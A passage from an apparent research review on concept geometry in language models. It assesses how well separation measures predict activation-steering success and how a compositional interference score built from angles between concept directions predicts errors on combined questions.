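The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76 across all models and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Intrinsic dimension was by far the weakest predictor, even though it can capture curved structure that the other two measures miss. That kind of curvature therefore does not seem to explain why some behaviours are harder to steer.

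The high correlations may partly reflect the size of the push. The squared length of μ equals the average inner product of μ with the individual differences, so if all the differences have the same length L, ‖μ‖ is L times the agreement. Both predictors therefore tend to be higher when μ is longer, and a longer μ also means a larger push at the same multiplier unless the researchers first scale μ to a fixed length. Another reason for caution is that separation did not predict steering effects in Bas and Novak's study, which tested a more varied set of behaviours than Bhattarai and Alhanai's multiple-choice questions.

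To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, but a correlation of only −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that a vector points where the editor intended, but not that other concepts lie far away, so reliable steering can still have large side effects.

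### Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

Geometry has been more successful at predicting where an unedited model will fail. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations such a model would get wrong. The aim is to choose which test questions to write when there are too many combinations to try them all.

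Lu and colleagues start from superposition. In theory, a network can recover overlapping features exactly as long as few are active together. But when the active features point in similar directions, recovery becomes sensitive to noise and to flaws in the readouts. They expect real models to have such flaws, and therefore to make more errors when a question combines concepts with similar directions.

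They measure the similarity with a score called compositional interference. For n directions a₁, …, aₙ that are relevant to a question,

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For each of the n directions, the absolute cosines with the other directions are added up, and the score is the largest sum divided by n. If three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the sums are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and the score is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. For two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine between them.

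Lu and colleagues first tested the score on small transformers trained to follow artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". The models had 8 to 64 dimensions and were trained on 4% to 80% of the possible commands. Apart from models that failed or succeeded on nearly everything, accuracy on new commands was lower where interference was higher, and the score's ranking was significantly better than a random one in every case.

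The next test used two-step questions, such as "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" The researchers took one direction from "Who wrote *1984*?" and another from "When was George Orwell born?" They used only cases in which the model could answer both simple questions, so any error came from combining them. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 in Llama-3.2-3B. The relationship was similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

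The last test asked for facts in other languages. A fact's direction came from the English question, and each language's subspace came from 1,200 passages of text in that language. Lu and colleagues then ranked the facts by interference within each language and measured how well the ranking put the model's errors first. The ranking scored higher than expected from a random ranking in every language for Llama-3.2-3B and the two other models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training in both English and Chinese lets it store facts directly in Chinese, so it would not need to combine an English-like fact with a language.

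This is good evidence that angles contain information about a model's errors, but the correlation of −0.855 overstates how well they predict the answer to any one question. The correlation is between group averages, which remove most of the variation between individual questions. A random ranking is also a weak baseline. The method still requires some testing, because the researchers used a tenth of the combined questions to choose the layer.

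In the raw activations, the angles mostly reflected the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues identified clusters of similar prompts by inspecting plots and subtracted each cluster's average before computing any cosine. The score in the language test, unlike the overlap score, also depends on the choice of axes within the subspace. If a fact direction lies along one axis of a plane, its absolute cosines with the two axes sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45° raises that sum to 1.41, while the sum of the squared cosines stays at 1.

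The theory behind the score predicts only a modest effect for two concepts, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments. Lu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the recovery error when a model's linear readouts differ slightly from ideal ones. For two unit vectors, the part of the limit that depends on the angle between them is proportional to √(1 + |cos|), which rises by 14% as the cosine goes from 0 to 0.3.

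The cosine between two concept directions is better suited to predicting errors on combined questions than side effects of editing. A combined question needs both concepts at once, so any overlap between them can affect the answer. That answer is either right or wrong, so a symmetric score loses no information, whereas editing one concept often affects another without the reverse being true. Lu and colleagues also did not steer or ablate anything, so the model produced the activations itself, at their usual strengths. Low interference between two concepts suggests that a model can combine them in an answer, but these experiments did not test whether editing one would leave the other intact.
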